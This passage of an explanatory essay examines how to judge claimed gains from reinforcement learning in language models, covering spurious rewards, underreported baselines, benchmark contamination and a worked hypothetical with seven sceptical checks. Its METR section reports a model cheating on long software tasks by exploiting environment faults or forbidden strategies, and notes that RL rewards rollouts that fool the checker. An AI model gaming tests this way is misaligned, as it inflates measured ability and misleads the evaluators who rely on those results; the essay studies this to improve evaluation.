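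Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a different objection in a May 2025 essay. They compared the starting scores in seven prominent RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were too low, and in several cases the model after RL did worse than a properly tested starting model. Possible causes of the low scores include unsuitable prompts, tight output limits and failures to read the model's answer. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the official scores used worked examples in the prompt.

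Wu, Zhang and colleagues themselves found that the official chat template, a fixed layout for the conversation, sharply lowered the scores of the Qwen base models, which had never trained on it. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template.

A low starting score explains why the model had so much room to improve, but not how a random reward could help it do so. The three explanations are compatible, since clipping could push the model towards correct solutions it had already memorised. Some evidence doesn't fit any of them well. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), another group of researchers argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model too, though only on two kinds of logic puzzle.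 *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

Contamination also complicates the pass@k comparisons in mathematics. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems word for word when given the first 60 per cent of each. Base models may therefore have solved some problems by recall when allowed many attempts, which would make RL's contribution look smaller than it is.

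### Cheating and the time horizon

A grader can also give credit for work that the model never did. In June 2026, the research organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on long software tasks. METR summarises such tests as a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a horizon of 11 hours may take far less than 11 hours to finish a task of that length.

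METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
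|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose an agent attempts 50 long tasks, completes 10 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 20. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts as success, and 33 per cent if the tester excludes the attempts that involved cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the agent could not have done the work honestly, which may be too harsh. Excluding those attempts assumes the remaining tasks are typical, but doing so in METR's test removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

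METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results that OpenAI shared, and from the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

The highest figure is the most misleading as evidence of planning, because a task that takes a person several days normally requires a long series of dependent decisions, while a model that cheats may need only a few steps. METR didn't test any version of the model from before RL, so the result doesn't show whether RL caused the cheating. RL can encourage cheating, though, because a rollout that fools the checker earns the same outcome reward as one that solves the task.

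### Seven checks on a claimed planning gain

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the shop assistant on 5,000 transcripts and then trains it with RL on 2,000 orders from abroad. The return terms for these orders depend on the customer's country, and the customer's record closes as soon as the assistant opens the order. So the assistant must look up the country before opening the order, several steps before using that information. The prompt explains these rules.

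On 400 test orders, the share of correct refunds rises from 24 to 61 per cent, and the developer announces that RL has taught the assistant to plan. With 400 orders, differences of less than about 7 points could easily be chance. A sceptic runs seven checks:

| Check | Invented result | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Search the demonstrations | None of the 5,000 transcripts looks up the country first | SFT taught the assistant this opening |
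| Train on the same 2,000 orders without RL | SFT on correct solutions: 63%; repeated RFT: 49% | Only RL could have produced the gain |
| Sample the starting policy 100,000 times | 0.8% of rollouts look up the country first | RL invented the opening |
| Audit the steps | Correct refunds that used the right country: 3 before RL, 190 after | The gain comes from lucky answers |
| Replace the reward with a random one | 26% | Any RL on these orders would have raised the score |
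| Change the grader | 33% before RL, 62% after; no sign of tampering | The gain is mostly format, or comes from cheating |
| Test orders that need a longer plan | 3% before RL, 4% after | The assistant learned to plan its lookups in general |

The search covers only the fine-tuning data, so the opening could still come from pretraining. The SFT model already used it in about one in 125 sampled attempts before RL, so about 6 per cent of GRPO groups of eight would contain an example for RL to reinforce. If the opening had never appeared in the samples, they would only have put an upper limit on its frequency.

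The comparison with SFT shows that correct demonstrations would have worked as well as RL, but RL did not need them. RFT gets 25 of the 37 points by imitating the assistant's own successes, when it is repeated on fresh attempts for as many rounds as RL. The other 12 points must come from something else in GRPO, perhaps its use of failures.

The audit matters here because the standard return terms happen to give the right refund for about a third of foreign orders. Before RL, 93 of the 96 correct refunds were right only because of this coincidence, compared with 54 of 244 afterwards. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found that RL raised scores on a scheduling problem and a number-sequence problem, but often by reinforcing superficial rules of thumb. As in the rewrite grammar, a program should check the steps themselves, using the assistant's tool calls because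 its written explanations are a poor substitute. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that reasoning can become less relevant to the answer during RL, although on the hardest MATH problems its quality improved along with accuracy.

The sceptic can do the random-reward run by shuffling the real rewards within each group of rollouts. Each group keeps the same number of successes and the same advantage sizes, but the advantages no longer depend on what the assistant did. If the shuffled run had reached 55 per cent, the rewards would have had little to do with the gain. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends controls of this kind. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to estimate how much a model can improve without feedback on correctness.

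The developer's grader reads the refund amount only from a line that begins "Refund:". A second grader accepts the amount anywhere in the reply and also checks that the assistant has not altered the shop's records. With the second grader, the gain shrinks from 37 points to 29, so about a fifth of it came from the format. This check is a sensible first step because it only rescores existing replies. Only the random-reward run and the comparisons with SFT and RFT require new training.

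A real improvement therefore remains after six checks, but the last one undermines the claim about planning. It uses 200 gift orders, which require the assistant to open the buyer's record before the recipient's and make six calls instead of four. Although the prompt also explains this, the RL model opens the recipient's record first in 94 per cent of attempts and then cannot work out the refund. When the tester makes the first call for it, the model completes 70 per cent of the gift orders, so the length of the task is not the main obstacle.

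RL turned a rare opening into a routine one, and the assistant uses it even when the prompt shows that it will fail. The case for planning would be much stronger if the assistant had chosen the right opening for each kind of order without any training on gifts.
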